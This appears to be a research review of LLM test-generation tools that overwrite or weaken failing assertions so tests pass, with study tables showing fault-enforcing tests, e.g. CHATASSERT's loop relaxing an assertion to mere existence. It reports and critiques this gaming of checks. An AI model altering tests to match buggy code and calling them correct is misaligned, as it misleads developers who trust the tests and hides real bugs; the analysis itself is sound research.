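| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, with the right expected value | 63 | 67.5 |
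| Pass, with the code's wrong value | 0 | 5 |
| False failures | 27 | 22.5 |
| True failures | 7 | 2.5 |
| Fail, with neither value right | 3 | 2.5 |

Overwriting still raises accuracy from 70% to 90%, however the errors are related, because it sets every expected value to the code's output. But only 9% of failures now reveal a bug, compared with 19% before. Discarding the failing tests would also no longer leave only correct ones, because 5 of the 10 fault-enforcing tests in the final suite were there before the tool changed anything.

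If very few failures are true, the model may have copied the code's mistakes into the tests, so the low number alone doesn't justify overwriting them all. If the model did copy those mistakes, overwriting does less additional damage, and most of the loss happened when the model wrote the tests.

Functions with few possible outputs have the same problem even when the code doesn't influence the model. If `is_leap_year` wrongly returns `True` and the model's expected value is also wrong, that value must be `True`, because it is the only wrong answer. The test then passes, so a repair step that acts on failures leaves it unchanged.

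Generated tests can also miss bugs because of the inputs they use. Shi and colleagues found that when a function could receive a missing value (`null`), the tests tried one in 34.8% of cases. The figure was 23.8% for negative numbers and 38.8% for empty inputs. If programmers also tend to overlook such inputs, then p is higher on the inputs the models test than on those they skip. Overwriting would then look safe partly because the tests skip inputs on which the code is more likely to be wrong.

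### Why the usual scores cannot show the loss

Studies of test generation mostly report pass rate, code coverage and mutation score. None of these would go down in the example where overwriting reduced accuracy from 60% to 40%.

Overwriting would raise the pass rate from 24% to 100% if the outputs are repeatable and the tool can overwrite every failing assertion. The pass rate measures agreement between the tests and the code, and overwriting creates that agreement by copying the code's output into the tests.

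Coverage depends on which parts of the code a test runs. The call `is_leap_year(1900)` runs the same line whether the test expects `True` or `False`. Shi and colleagues point out that a test with an incorrect assertion can fail and still add to coverage. If researchers count only passing tests, as Konstantinou and colleagues did, overwriting raises coverage whether the new expected value is right or wrong.

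The mutation score has the advantage of depending on the expected values, but a test can score well by recording a bug's output. A tool makes mutants by changing the current code. A test that runs a function and checks nothing will miss most of them, while a recorded value often detects them because many changes to the code alter the output. The tests must first pass on the unchanged code, so a correct test that fails because of a bug is excluded before scoring. If its expected value is overwritten with the observed output, the test is kept and gets credit for every mutant that returns something else.

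It can even earn credit for rejecting the correct program. Suppose a programmer knows the full leap-year rule but types the last comparison the wrong way round:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 != 0)
```

This leap-year function wrongly returns `True` for 1900 and `False` for 2000, and a tool records both results as expected values. One mutant fixes the bug by changing the last `!=` to `==`. Both tests fail on this mutant, so the mutation score counts it as killed, just as it would count a mutant that breaks something. Noticing the error requires the specification, which isn't used to calculate the score.

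A high mutation score can still be good evidence that a suite will catch future regressions. A suite that detects many small artificial changes will probably also detect a later change that breaks a working function. In MuTAP's experiment with student programs, the tests that killed more mutants of the correct solutions also found more of the students' bugs. But a high score isn't evidence that the suite will catch a bug that was already in the program when the tool made the mutants.

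Measuring that loss requires programs with known faults and correct versions for comparison. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* suggests running the original and the repaired tests on the same faults. Such an experiment would count the faults that the model's original tests exposed and check how many the repaired tests still expose.

### Repair can also make assertions weaker

Even if the code is correct, making tests pass can reduce what they detect. Li, Yu and Yuan (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, studied this with CHATASSERT, which sends a failure message back to the model and asks for a new assertion. In one example, a test adds a connection to a pool and should check that the pool now contains one connection. The model looked up the pool under the wrong name, `"default"`, and asserted that the count was 1. When this failed, it asserted that the count was greater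 than 0. That failed too, so the model asserted only that the object managing the connections existed. This passed, but it didn't check whether the new connection was added. The researchers' own method, DCAware, produced an assertion that used the right name and checked for exactly one connection.

Overwriting by rule would have kept the assertion exact. It would presumably have recorded that the pool called `"default"` contains 0 connections, which is true and precise but has little to do with the test's purpose.

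The experiment used 500 problems from 38 open-source Java projects. Each problem was a test with its assertion removed, and the model had to supply one. The researchers treated the current version of the code as correct and confirmed that all the human-written assertions passed on it.

The researchers measured fault detection by generating mutants and comparing the model's assertion with the human one. The score for each problem is the number of mutants the generated test killed divided by the number the human-written test killed, counting only mutants within the behaviour that the human-written test exercises. A generated test that fails on the original code scores zero. The researchers averaged the scores over the 362 problems on which mutation testing worked and the human-written test killed at least one mutant.

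They also calculated the average for the problems on which every method produced a passing test (152 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 183 for GPT-5-mini). "Direct prompting" in the table means asking the model once, without feedback.

| Model and method | Pass rate | Fault detection, 362 problems | Fault detection, shared problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, direct prompting | 55.0% | 50.8% | 92.8% |
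| Qwen3-Coder-30B, CHATASSERT | 68.4% | 59.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, DCAware | 80.8% | 73.2% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, direct prompting | 61.4% | 54.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, CHATASSERT | 73.2% | 61.6% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, DCAware | 88.2% | 78.2% | 92.8% |

With Qwen3-Coder-30B, CHATASSERT raised the pass rate by 13 points over direct prompting. Fault detection over all 362 problems also rose, because a weak assertion that passes scores higher than a strong one that fails. On the problems where both methods passed, fault detection fell from 92.8% to 87.5%.

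Much of the score does not come from the assertion. The researchers also tried `assertTrue(true)`, which can never fail, and it scored 39.8% on the same problems because some mutants crash before the test reaches its last line. Direct prompting's assertions added 53 points to that baseline and CHATASSERT's added 48, so the five-point drop is about a tenth of what direct prompting's assertions contributed.

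Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the repair loop, which pushes the model to produce assertions that pass, and the easiest way to do that is to check less. They found that assertions which passed only at later stages of the loop detected fewer faults. This fits their explanation, though the problems that reach the later stages are probably also harder. CHATASSERT's first prompt also differs from direct prompting because it contains summaries of the code and sometimes examples of other tests, so the comparison on shared problems does not isolate the effect of repair.

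DCAware gives the model values observed at runtime before it writes the assertion. The model first reads a shortened version of the relevant code and lists expressions to evaluate. A debugger runs the test up to the missing assertion and evaluates them, and the model then writes its assertion once, with no repair afterwards. In one example, the model listed the status of a web server's response to a faulty request, the debugger returned error 400, and the model asserted that status. This assertion killed both mutants that the human-written assertion had killed.

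This avoids the pressure to keep weakening a failed assertion, and the table suggests it works well on correct code. But the expected value can still come from the program's own behaviour. If a bug made the server return the wrong status, the debugger would report that status, and the model could write an exact assertion that requires it. Li and colleagues leave code with existing bugs to future work.

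## How common is overwriting in test-generation tools?

There is no reliable figure for the percentage of test-generation tools that overwrite failing assertions. Two large reviews come closest to a full count, but neither sorts tools by whether they overwrite. Mughal and Bilal classify 83 studies by the authority behind the oracle, and *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* classifies 178 publications by the part of test generation they work on.

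The reviews and the tools' own papers support a rough estimate. Tools commonly change a failing test until it passes. Using a fixed rule to replace the expected value seems less common than sending the failure back to the model, though the model can also copy the observed value. About three in ten peer-reviewed studies of oracles for ordinary software rely mainly on the existing code.

### Studies that treat the code as the authority

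Mughal and Bilal gave each study one primary source of authority and gave 61 of them a secondary source as well, which makes 144 labels in total:

| Source of authority | Primary source | Primary or secondary source |
|---|---|---|
| Specification-derived | 35 | 42 |
| Implementation-derived | 17 | 31 |
| Model-parametric | 17 | 27 |
| Human-elicited | 7 | 25 |
| Reference-differential | 5 | 8 |
| Regression-from-prior-version | 2 | 7 |
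| Implicit-intrinsic | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 83 | 144 |

The existing code, or the tests already written for it, is the primary authority in 17 studies (20%) and a secondary authority in another 14, for a total of 31 studies (37%).

The share is higher for general-purpose software, the kind that unit-test generators usually handle. The code is the main authority in 16 of the 54 studies of such software (30%), but in only one of the 29 studies of other areas, such as mobile apps, industrial controllers and autonomous driving. In all 17 of these studies, the oracle works without any external specification.

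Few studies check their oracles in a way that could expose a bad expected value. Mughal and Bilal found that 52 of the 83 studies compare the generated oracle with one already taken as correct, 19 inspect oracles by hand, 13 use mutants to see whether the oracle catches faults, and 3 do not check it at all. Comparison with a known oracle is weak evidence here, because if the known assertion passes on the current code, a value copied from that code will usually agree with it. As described earlier, mutants made from the current code cannot show that the code was already wrong.

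### Why the true share could be higher or lower

MuTAP, TestART and YATE all overwrite failing assertions by rule, but none of them is among the 17 studies. One reason is that Mughal and Bilal searched for papers with a term such as "test oracle", "assertion generation" or "metamorphic testing" in the title, abstract or keywords. The abstracts of the MuTAP and TestART papers are about generating tests and contain none of the search terms.

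The rules for including a study work in the same direction. Mughal and Bilal wanted studies in which a language model supplies or determines the oracle, and 55 of the 60 papers they rejected after reading the full text lacked this focus. An overwriting tool can easily fall outside that scope, because it replaces the model's expected value with the program's output. Mughal and Bilal also excluded preprints, which make up 47 of the 178 publications in the larger review.

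Other studies count as implementation-derived although they do not overwrite anything. One of the 17 is PostcondBench, a benchmark of how well models infer postconditions, the conditions that must hold when a function finishes. Generators such as EvoSuite also take their expected values from the code, but they have no earlier expected value to replace.

Some tools are hard to classify. Mughal and Bilal coded the studies twice, and the two passes disagreed on the primary source for 8 of 48 studies from the database search and 4 of 29 from the citation search. In one case the second pass moved a study from implementation-derived to model-parametric. An overwritten assertion has features of both categories, because the model predicts a value that is later replaced with the program's output.

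The figure of 17 of 83 shows that a sizeable part of the research on oracles treats the current code as the standard, an assumption overwriting depends on. It doesn't set a minimum or maximum for how common overwriting is.

### What named tools do when an assertion fails

The papers behind individual tools give more direct evidence. GEM, short for Generate-Execute-Mutate, is one tool that Mughal and Bilal do count among the 17. Celik and Mahmoud explain in *GEM* that it writes tests for Python, Java and C++, runs them and sends any errors back to the model, up to three times. Once the tests pass, GEM makes mutants of the code, picks up to ten that the tests missed and asks the model for stronger assertions. If the new tests fail, they go through the repair loop again, so the model gets a second chance to change its expected values to match the code.

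The table compares GEM with four tools from the earlier sections. The last column matters because readers can judge the resulting tests only if the paper states its assumptions about the code.

| Tool | Response to a failing assertion | What the paper takes the code to be |
|---|---|---|
| MuTAP | Overwrites by rule, or drops the assertion if the code rejects the type of the input | Calls the program's output the expected output, and uses reference solutions in its experiments |
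| TestART | Overwrites by rule, then asks the model once, then discards the test | Calls the observed value the correct one |
| YATE | Overwrites by rule, then asks the model up to three times | Treats the observed output as the accepted standard, as in regression testing |
| CHATASSERT | Asks the model again with the failure message | States the assumption that the program has no bugs |
| GEM | Asks the model again, up to three times, and counts the attempt as failed if the tests still do not run | States that its feedback comes from the program and that it uses no independent specification |

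All five tools accept a test only once it matches the code's behavior. Three change tests by rule, and in the other two the model decides what to change. The table includes these tools because their papers describe a repair step in detail, so it can't show how common such steps are.

For several other tools, the evidence is second-hand. According to *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, CoverUp uses execution errors to repair its Python tests, and CasModaTest sends compiler errors and test failures back to the model. TestForge uses an agent, a model that decides for itself when to edit a test file, run the tests or look at the coverage. Celik and Mahmoud describe ChatUniTest as a mix of fixed rules and repairs by the model, while Gu and colleagues describe its repairs as mainly the model's work. Neither description is detailed enough to show whether ChatUniTest's rules ever change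 an expected value or only fix problems such as missing imports.

Two tools in the same review handle failures differently. Meta's TestGen-LLM, which adds tests to existing Kotlin suites, keeps a new test only if it builds, passes repeatedly and increases coverage. It therefore discards any test that fails on the current code, whether the test or the code is at fault. CANDOR, the Java tool from *Hallucination to Consensus*, uses several agents to generate, run and repair tests, and others to review the oracles against specifications. The specifications give it a source of expected values other than the program's output.

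Of the 14 workflows the review compares, ten run tests during generation, eleven use a model to repair tests, and eight do both. In these eight, the model can be given a failed assertion and change it. The reviewers chose the workflows as examples, so eight out of 14 is not an estimate for all tools, and the repairs may address other problems. Still, the review names many tools in which a model makes the repairs, while its main example of repair by fixed rules is TestART.

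The comparison also shows how easily a summary can omit overwriting. MuTAP and CANDOR have identical entries in all six columns on existing tests and techniques. Both run tests, use a model to repair them, and use coverage or mutation feedback. MuTAP is marked as using a model for repair because its model fixes syntax errors, but there is no column for the rule that replaces expected values. The two rows differ only in the inputs, where CANDOR receives descriptions as well as source code.

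Coding assistants are harder to count than research tools. Celik and Mahmoud point out that products such as GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor can already edit code, run commands and interpret the results. Such an assistant can respond to a failed assertion by editing the test, editing the code or asking the user. Its choice may depend on the request, the model and the project, so we can't predict what it will do from a rule described in one paper.

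### How often the repair step changes an assertion

A tool may have an overwriting rule and rarely use it. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues report percentages for MuTAP, from which we can work out how much of a test suite the rule rewrote. For example, with the model Codex and a prompt without examples, 63.6% of the first assertions were wrong and the rule repaired 82.2% of those. Multiplying the two gives 52% of all the first assertions. The results for both models and both kinds of prompt are:

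| Model and prompt | First tests: share of assertions overwritten | Later tests: share of assertions overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, no examples | 52% | 17% |
| Codex, with examples | 54% | 17% |
| Llama 2 Chat, no examples | 49% | 22% |
| Llama 2 Chat, with examples | 55% | 10% |

About half of the expected values in the first tests therefore came from the program, not the model. MuTAP requests the later tests after adding repaired tests to the prompt.

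The experiment's design accounts for part of this high rate. The 164 problems come with written descriptions of what each function should do, but the researchers left these out of the prompt because real code often lacks them. With the descriptions, the models would probably have predicted more of the values correctly, and the rule would have changed fewer of them.

TestART's results also suggest frequent overwriting. Gu and colleagues tested it with GPT-3.5 on 8,192 methods from five Java projects. The model produced passing tests for 49.9% of the methods without the repair step and 78.6% with it, a gain of about 2,350 methods. Some of the gain came from fixing compilation errors, which doesn't involve expected values.

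We estimate from the shares and repair rates given earlier that TestART repaired `assertEquals` statements in about 26% of the errors that occurred while a test was running, and true-or-false and null assertions in about 25%. It repaired 75% of these errors overall, so about two thirds of its successful repairs at this stage changed an assertion to match what the code had done.

GEM provides figures for newer models, but they are harder to interpret. On 300 Python programs, the average number of repair attempts per program was 0.48 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.78 for Qwen3-Coder and 1.94 for Llama 4 Maverick. The two models with the fewest attempts produced a working set of tests for 80% and 72% of the programs, and the other two for 28% and 22%. Better models seem to need fewer repairs, which would mean fewer opportunities to overwrite assertions.

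However, an attempt in GEM is one request to fix whatever went wrong, and Celik and Mahmoud do not report how many requests led to a changed expected value. Between 18.5% and 23% of the Python programs failed because the dataset lacked import statements, which changing an assertion could not fix. For every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average number of attempts is also too low for every failed program to have used all three. For example, 20% of the programs failed with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the average would be at least 0.61 if each had used three attempts.

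Studies that count failures without repairing them report very different shares of assertion errors. In an analysis by Yuan and colleagues, cited in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, assertion errors made up 85.5% of the failures among tests that were executed. Shi and colleagues found an incorrect assertion in only 15.6% of test failures, but they also counted tests that did not compile. They also used newer models and more complex functions, so we can't treat the two figures as a trend. Estimates of how often overwriting occurs depend on which failures are counted, because a tool can overwrite an assertion only if the test compiles and runs as far as that assertion.

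### What the papers call the observed output

A paper's wording affects whether readers notice the practice. The clearest example is MuTAP, which calls its rule "Intended Behavior Repair" although the rule uses only the program's behaviour. The abstract is vaguer and mentions "specific post-processing steps" for tests with syntactic or functional errors. Someone who read only the abstract would not learn that the tool rewrote about half of the first expected values.

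Gu and colleagues use similar language for TestART, writing that one of its templates replaces a wrong or outdated value with the "correct current actual value". They measure correctness by whether a test compiles and passes, and they label their coverage figures for methods with passing tests "correct test". A fault-enforcing test counts as correct under these definitions. CasModaTest's accuracy of 77.16% has the same problem, because a test only has to pass and call the intended method to count as accurate.

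Gu and colleagues allow for a fault in the program in one place, where they explain that an exception during a test usually means either a potential error in the code or a mistake in how the test handles exceptions. TestART's template treats both cases alike, catching the exception and adding the comment "Expected". If the code was at fault, a later reader of the test sees the bug described as planned behaviour.

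The word "hallucination" can also hide a true failure. Mughal and Bilal define it as a model asserting behaviour that the system does not exhibit, and 60 of their 83 studies deal with it in some way. The faulty leap-year function returns `True` for 1900, so a model that correctly asserts `False` is hallucinating by this definition. The definition works well when the system is known to be right. The most common remedy, as Mughal and Bilal describe it, is to run each candidate oracle and discard those that reject behaviour known to be correct, but on new code a tool has only the current behaviour to compare with.

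The papers on CHATASSERT and YATE state the assumption more openly, as the table of tools shows. Celik and Mahmoud go further by applying the limitation to their own results. They call GEM "implementation-driven" and warn that its higher mutation scores may not mean that its tests match an external specification or would find more real bugs.

Such a statement becomes more important when a tool moves from an experiment to everyday use. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues tried MuTAP on reference solutions, but they also suggest adding it to GitHub Copilot's test generation to propose tests to developers. A developer's code may still contain bugs, and a test whose expected value came from "Intended Behavior Repair" would look as though someone had checked it against the intended behavior.

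## Do the resulting tests preserve bugs?

The leap-year example showed how overwriting turns a test that correctly fails into one that enforces the bug. How often this happens in real code is harder to measure, because somebody has to know where the bugs are. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding faults to code they trust and showing a language model only the faulty version.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, did this with three open-source Python projects, SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). Their test generator re-prompts the model after each run, as CHATASSERT and GEM do, instead of overwriting failing assertions by a fixed rule. The results therefore apply most directly to repair by re-prompting.

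### Injecting faults and sorting the tests

Developers on these projects propose changes as pull requests, which others review before merging. The researchers took 145 merged pull requests and treated the code after each one as correct. They then made 60,780 mutants of this code, with faults in the functions that the pull request had changed or in other methods of the same class.

Most mutants did not reach the main experiment. The researchers first ran each project's own tests and dropped every mutant that made one fail, reasoning that developers would not have merged such code. This removed 58.6% of the mutants in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and only 16.0% in pandas. Some of the remaining mutants behaved exactly like the original, so no test could tell them apart. To filter these out, the researchers showed a language model both versions and gave it up to eight attempts to write a test that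 passes on the original and fails on the mutant. This left 17,538 mutants.

For each of these, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the diff between them. It never saw the correct version. It had to write a passing test that ran the changed lines, with up to six turns to revise the test after seeing the results.

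The researchers then ran the final test on the faulty and the correct code and sorted it into one of four classes. The last column applies them to the function that only checks `year % 4 == 0`:

| Class | Faulty code | Correct code | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | `is_leap_year(1900) == False` |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | `is_leap_year(1900) == True` |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | `is_leap_year(2024) == True` |
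| Invalid | Fails | Fails | `is_leap_year(2024) == False` |

A fault-revealing test produces a true failure, while an invalid test usually produces a false one. Only 5.2% of the invalid tests failed to load, and the rest ran and then failed.

### More tests enforced the fault than revealed it

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests classified | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
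| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

There were 3.5 to 6.5 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones. The exact shares are uncertain because pull requests differed a lot. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the fault-enforcing share runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. But in every project, the interval for fault-enforcing tests lies entirely above the one for fault-revealing tests. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one injected fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

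Tools such as CoverUp and TestForge, whose design the researchers followed, accept a test only if it passes on the code they are given. A fault-revealing test fails on that code by definition, so these tools can never accept one. The experiment includes 626 fault-revealing tests only because the researchers also kept tests that still failed after the last turn, which an ordinary tool would not have given to its user.

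If we remove the tests that such a tool would discard, only the weak and fault-enforcing ones remain, and the fault-enforcing share rises to 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas. About one in nine of the 5,389 tests we removed had exposed the bug.

The researchers classified only the final version of each test, so a test counts as fault-enforcing even if the model first wrote the right expected value and changed it to match the code after the test failed. The table doesn't show how many of the 2,482 fault-enforcing tests were changed this way.

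Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests, depending on the project, expected the code to raise an exception, compared with only 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing tests. In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with the default settings raised an error. The generated test required that error, which turned a crash that a tool could have reported into expected behaviour. Even when tests that expected exceptions were excluded, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by 2.6 to 4.3 times.

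### What happens to these tests later

The researchers next followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through later pull requests. For each pull request, they put the same fault into the newer code and ran the test with and without the fault. At the end of the recorded history, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still passed with the fault present. The researchers dropped nearly all the others from the analysis because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault.

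Only seven tests, all from pandas, began to detect their fault. In five cases, the fault had replaced one name in a list of software dependencies with an empty string. A later version of pandas tried to import every name on the list and crashed on the empty one.

Nobody in the simulation reviewed the tests or reported a bug, which makes this persistence less surprising. The researchers followed the tests for a median of four to nine months, depending on the project. The 83% to 91% figures therefore mostly reflect how rarely developers rewrote the faulty code in that time.

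The results for the projects' own tests are more informative, because a developer's test could have exposed the fault even while the generated test accepted it. Developers' tests did this at some later pull request for 36.3% of the fault-enforcing tests in SciPy, but for only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas. The existing tests had missed all the faults at the start, so detecting one later required a new test or a change in the surrounding code.

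Charoosaei and colleagues also added faults one at a time from successive pull requests, until some versions of the code contained more than 20. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults, while the projects' own tests caught at least 14% to 30% of them. Other faults in the code almost never changed a generated test's result. The researchers describe this as a deliberately harsh test that does not represent how faults build up in practice.

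### How far the figures apply

Every test in the experiment was written for code with a fault in or near the changed functions, so the main result, that 8% to 17% of tests enforced bugs, doesn't apply to all the tests in a project that uses such a tool. If only one pull request in ten contained such a fault, the share across all generated tests would be roughly 1% to 2%.

The faults were also artificial. Filtering removed the easier ones, which the projects' own tests had already caught, and some of the hardest, because a model had to be able to write a test for each fault after seeing both versions. The researchers inspected the fault-revealing tests by hand and found that many concerned obvious and unrealistic mistakes. The fault-revealing share could be even lower for real bugs.

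Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model in the experiment. A stronger model might recognise more of the faults, but it might also be better at producing passing tests. Charoosaei and colleagues think the second effect could make the problem worse, and they leave the question to future work.

If a rule had overwritten the failing assertions in the tests that still failed after six turns, each fault-revealing test would have become fault-enforcing, because its new expected value would have been the faulty output. By a rough estimate, this alone would have raised the fault-enforcing share of all tests to 19.4% in SciPy, 10.8% in Qiskit and 21.6% in pandas. Invalid tests whose inputs exposed the fault would also have become fault-enforcing, and the other invalid tests would have become weak. The estimate assumes that every failure came from an assertion the rule could rewrite.

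### Copying a bug while reading the code

Charoosaei and colleagues name two causes of fault-enforcing tests. The acceptance rule leads the tool to revise or discard any test that contradicts the code, and the model may also take its expected values from the faulty code while reading it, before running any test. Their experiment can't separate the two causes because every test went through the same loop.

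Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) studied the second cause in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, with four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3, and tests from 24 Java repositories. In one task, the models judged whether an assertion was right. The researchers combined correct and faulty code with correct and wrong assertions to see whether a fault in the code changed the verdict. In the other task, the models wrote the assertion.

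The models were more likely to capture what the code did than what it was supposed to do, and in some cases their accuracy was below 50%. They were better at writing assertions than at judging them. They also performed up to 15.4% better when the tests used names written by developers rather than generated by EvoSuite. Unlike `test_2`, a name such as `test_1900_is_not_a_leap_year` contains part of the specification.

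*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, gives a clearer estimate of how much reading faulty code matters. It uses three collections of Python tasks, and each task has a written description, a reference solution and a set of tests. Five models wrote ten solutions per task. The researchers excluded faulty solutions that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests, then kept the one for each task that failed the fewest, if any remained. The bugs were therefore fairly subtle mistakes that language models had made themselves.

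The models then wrote tests from the description, from the faulty code or from both. The repair loop fixed only compilation errors, so a failing assertion stayed as the model had written it. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution.

The researchers also imitated a conversation with a coding assistant by inserting the faulty solution as if the model had just written it, then asking the model for tests. These tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model wrote tests in a new conversation with only the description.

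The table shows how much lower detection was than with the description alone. We read the paper's percentages as percentage points, which fits the overall drop from 25% to 14%.

| Model | Faulty code added to the description | Faulty code earlier in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 points | 10.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 points | 13.8 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 points | 17.7 points |
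| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 points | 7.9 points |

Adding the description hardly helped once the models had the code. Tests generated from both detected only 1.9 points more faults on average than tests generated from the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. Asking the models to summarise the code first, reason step by step or check their own tests did not remove the effect.

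The cause is probably the expected values. The tests covered about the same share of the code whether or not the model had seen it, and the description alone did not lead to more tests. Tests written from the description were often the least likely to use an input on which the faulty and reference solutions gave different outputs, yet they detected the most faults. This suggests that tests written from the code often triggered the bug but had the wrong expected values, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not check those values directly.

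Even without seeing the code, the models missed three quarters of the bugs. The researchers had selected bugs that were hard to find, and language models had introduced them when writing code from the same descriptions. A model that misreads a description may make the same mistake in the code and in the test.

Having the faulty code in the conversation reduced detection from 25%, for tests generated from the description alone, to 14%. If a pipeline accepts only passing tests, detection of these existing faults would fall to zero in both cases.

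### When a model ignores the code in front of it

A model doesn't always write tests that match the behavior of the code it reads. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) tested eight models on 22,374 variants of short Java and Python programs from CodeNet, a public dataset. They kept only programs that passed all of a model's tests, changed an average of one line in each to alter its behavior, and asked the same model for new tests in a fresh session. The model saw only the changed program, with no description of its purpose.

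One program reads a number n and then n strings, and prints how many of the strings are distinct. The researchers changed it to read only n − 1 strings. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected the output 10, although the changed program it was given prints 9. An overwriting tool would have changed the expected output to 9.

Across all the programs with changed behaviour, the models wrote 119,163 tests, of which 23,977 failed. Of the failing tests, 23,737 passed on the original programs and also ran the changed line. Haroon and colleagues suspect that the models recognised the programs from training and expected the familiar behaviour.

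Haroon and colleagues count the 23,737 tests that pass on the original program but fail on the changed one against the models, because they treat the changed program as the new standard. If the change is a bug, however, these tests reveal it. They make up about 20% of all the tests, compared with at most 4.8% in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The ranking of the models could also reverse. GPT-5 Mini's tests passed most often on the changed programs, at 82.9%. Haroon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model adapts well, but it may also mean that its tests are the most likely to preserve a bug.

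Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. The CodeNet programs are short, self-contained and public, and the experiment used only those that each model could already test correctly. A model could recall much less about a company's internal pricing rules. The experiment also repaired only tests that did not compile, so no repair loop pushed the models to change the expected values in failing tests. Finally, the changes did not first have to pass an existing test suite.

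The study does not show how many tests enforced the changed behaviour, because its failure analysis reran only the failing tests on the original programs. Any tests that enforce a fault are among the 95,186 that passed.

The models also produced failing tests when nothing was wrong. After edits that left a program's behaviour unchanged, such as adding an empty `else` branch, the average pass rate fell from 100% to 78.9%. This is odd, because 99% of the failures after behaviour-changing edits did not occur on the original program. The two figures may differ in how they count tests that did not run, so we should not rely too heavily on the 99%.

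### Detecting real bugs

The experiments so far used mutants or bugs written by models. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compares generated and human-written tests on 29 real bugs from BugsInPy, a collection of past bugs in Python projects. The version of the code the model saw determines whether a high detection rate on such bugs is evidence that generated tests do not preserve them.

Suppose a model writes tests from the corrected leap-year function, and a tool keeps the ones that pass on it. One of them will assert that 1900 is not a leap year, and this test will fail on the old, faulty function. It has detected a real bug, but only in the sense that it would fail if the bug came back.

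An experiment can show that generated tests find existing bugs only if the model writes the tests from the faulty version or from a description, and the researchers keep the tests that fail. Success on the 29 bugs would count against the results above only under these conditions. Zhao and colleagues' Defects4J experiment, described earlier, compared the faulty and fixed versions, and seeing the faulty one led the model to write more tests that asserted the bug.

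Generated tests can also miss a bug without enforcing it. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) ran generated tests on faulty versions of programs and found that compilation problems prevented the detection of 87% of the bugs, on average across the models. When valid tests missed a bug, the main reason, in 75% of cases, was that they lacked the specific input needed to trigger it. Tests like these give false reassurance, but they don't fail when somebody fixes the bug.

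Newer models generate tests with fewer compilation problems. In the YATE experiments, most of the tests compiled even with plain prompting of GPT-4o-mini. As more tests compile and reach the faulty code, it matters more whether their expected values are correct.

### When software changes code to fit the tests

Unlike a programmer, an automatic repair program usually can't reject a fault-enforcing test as wrong. It starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and searches for a change to the code that makes every test pass.

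Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, tried to improve such programs by giving them more tests. EvoSuite generated these tests from the faulty code and recorded its outputs as the expected values. Some tests could therefore be fault-enforcing, meaning that every correct repair would fail them.

They tested two repair programs on 224 real Java bugs from Defects4J. The first, jGenProg, can produce several patches (changes to the code) that pass all the human-written tests. From these, the researchers picked the patch that failed the fewest generated tests. For one bug in a mathematics library, jGenProg had found a correct patch without the generated tests, but using them led to an incorrect patch in 13 of 30 runs. The incorrect patch passed all the generated tests because it left more of the program's behaviour unchanged, including behaviour that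 was wrong.

Choosing the patch with the fewest failures is already a cautious way to use the tests. For another bug, jGenProg found a correct patch in all 30 runs, but these patches failed 1.1 generated tests on average. A stricter rule that rejected every patch with a failing test would probably have discarded them.

The second repair program, Nopol, builds a patch from the conditions that the tests impose. The researchers added the generated tests one at a time and removed any test that left Nopol without a patch. In 21 of 30 runs, this produced a correct patch for one bug that Nopol had repaired incorrectly before. Nopol's first patch had created a condition that could never be true, and the added tests led it to a better one. Recorded outputs can therefore help where the original program already works.

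That was the only bug for which generated tests turned an incorrect patch into a correct one. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to having no automatic way to tell whether a generated test records correct behaviour or the bug. Their method for Nopol removes a fault-enforcing test only if it conflicts with the human-written tests. If those tests don't cover the faulty input, the generated test stays, and Nopol looks for a patch that keeps the bug.

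## What does a training reward computed from overwritten tests measure?

When generated tests supply the reward for training a code model, a wrong expected value affects the score of every program the model writes for that problem, and therefore what the model learns. What the score measures depends on which program's output the tool copied into the assertion.

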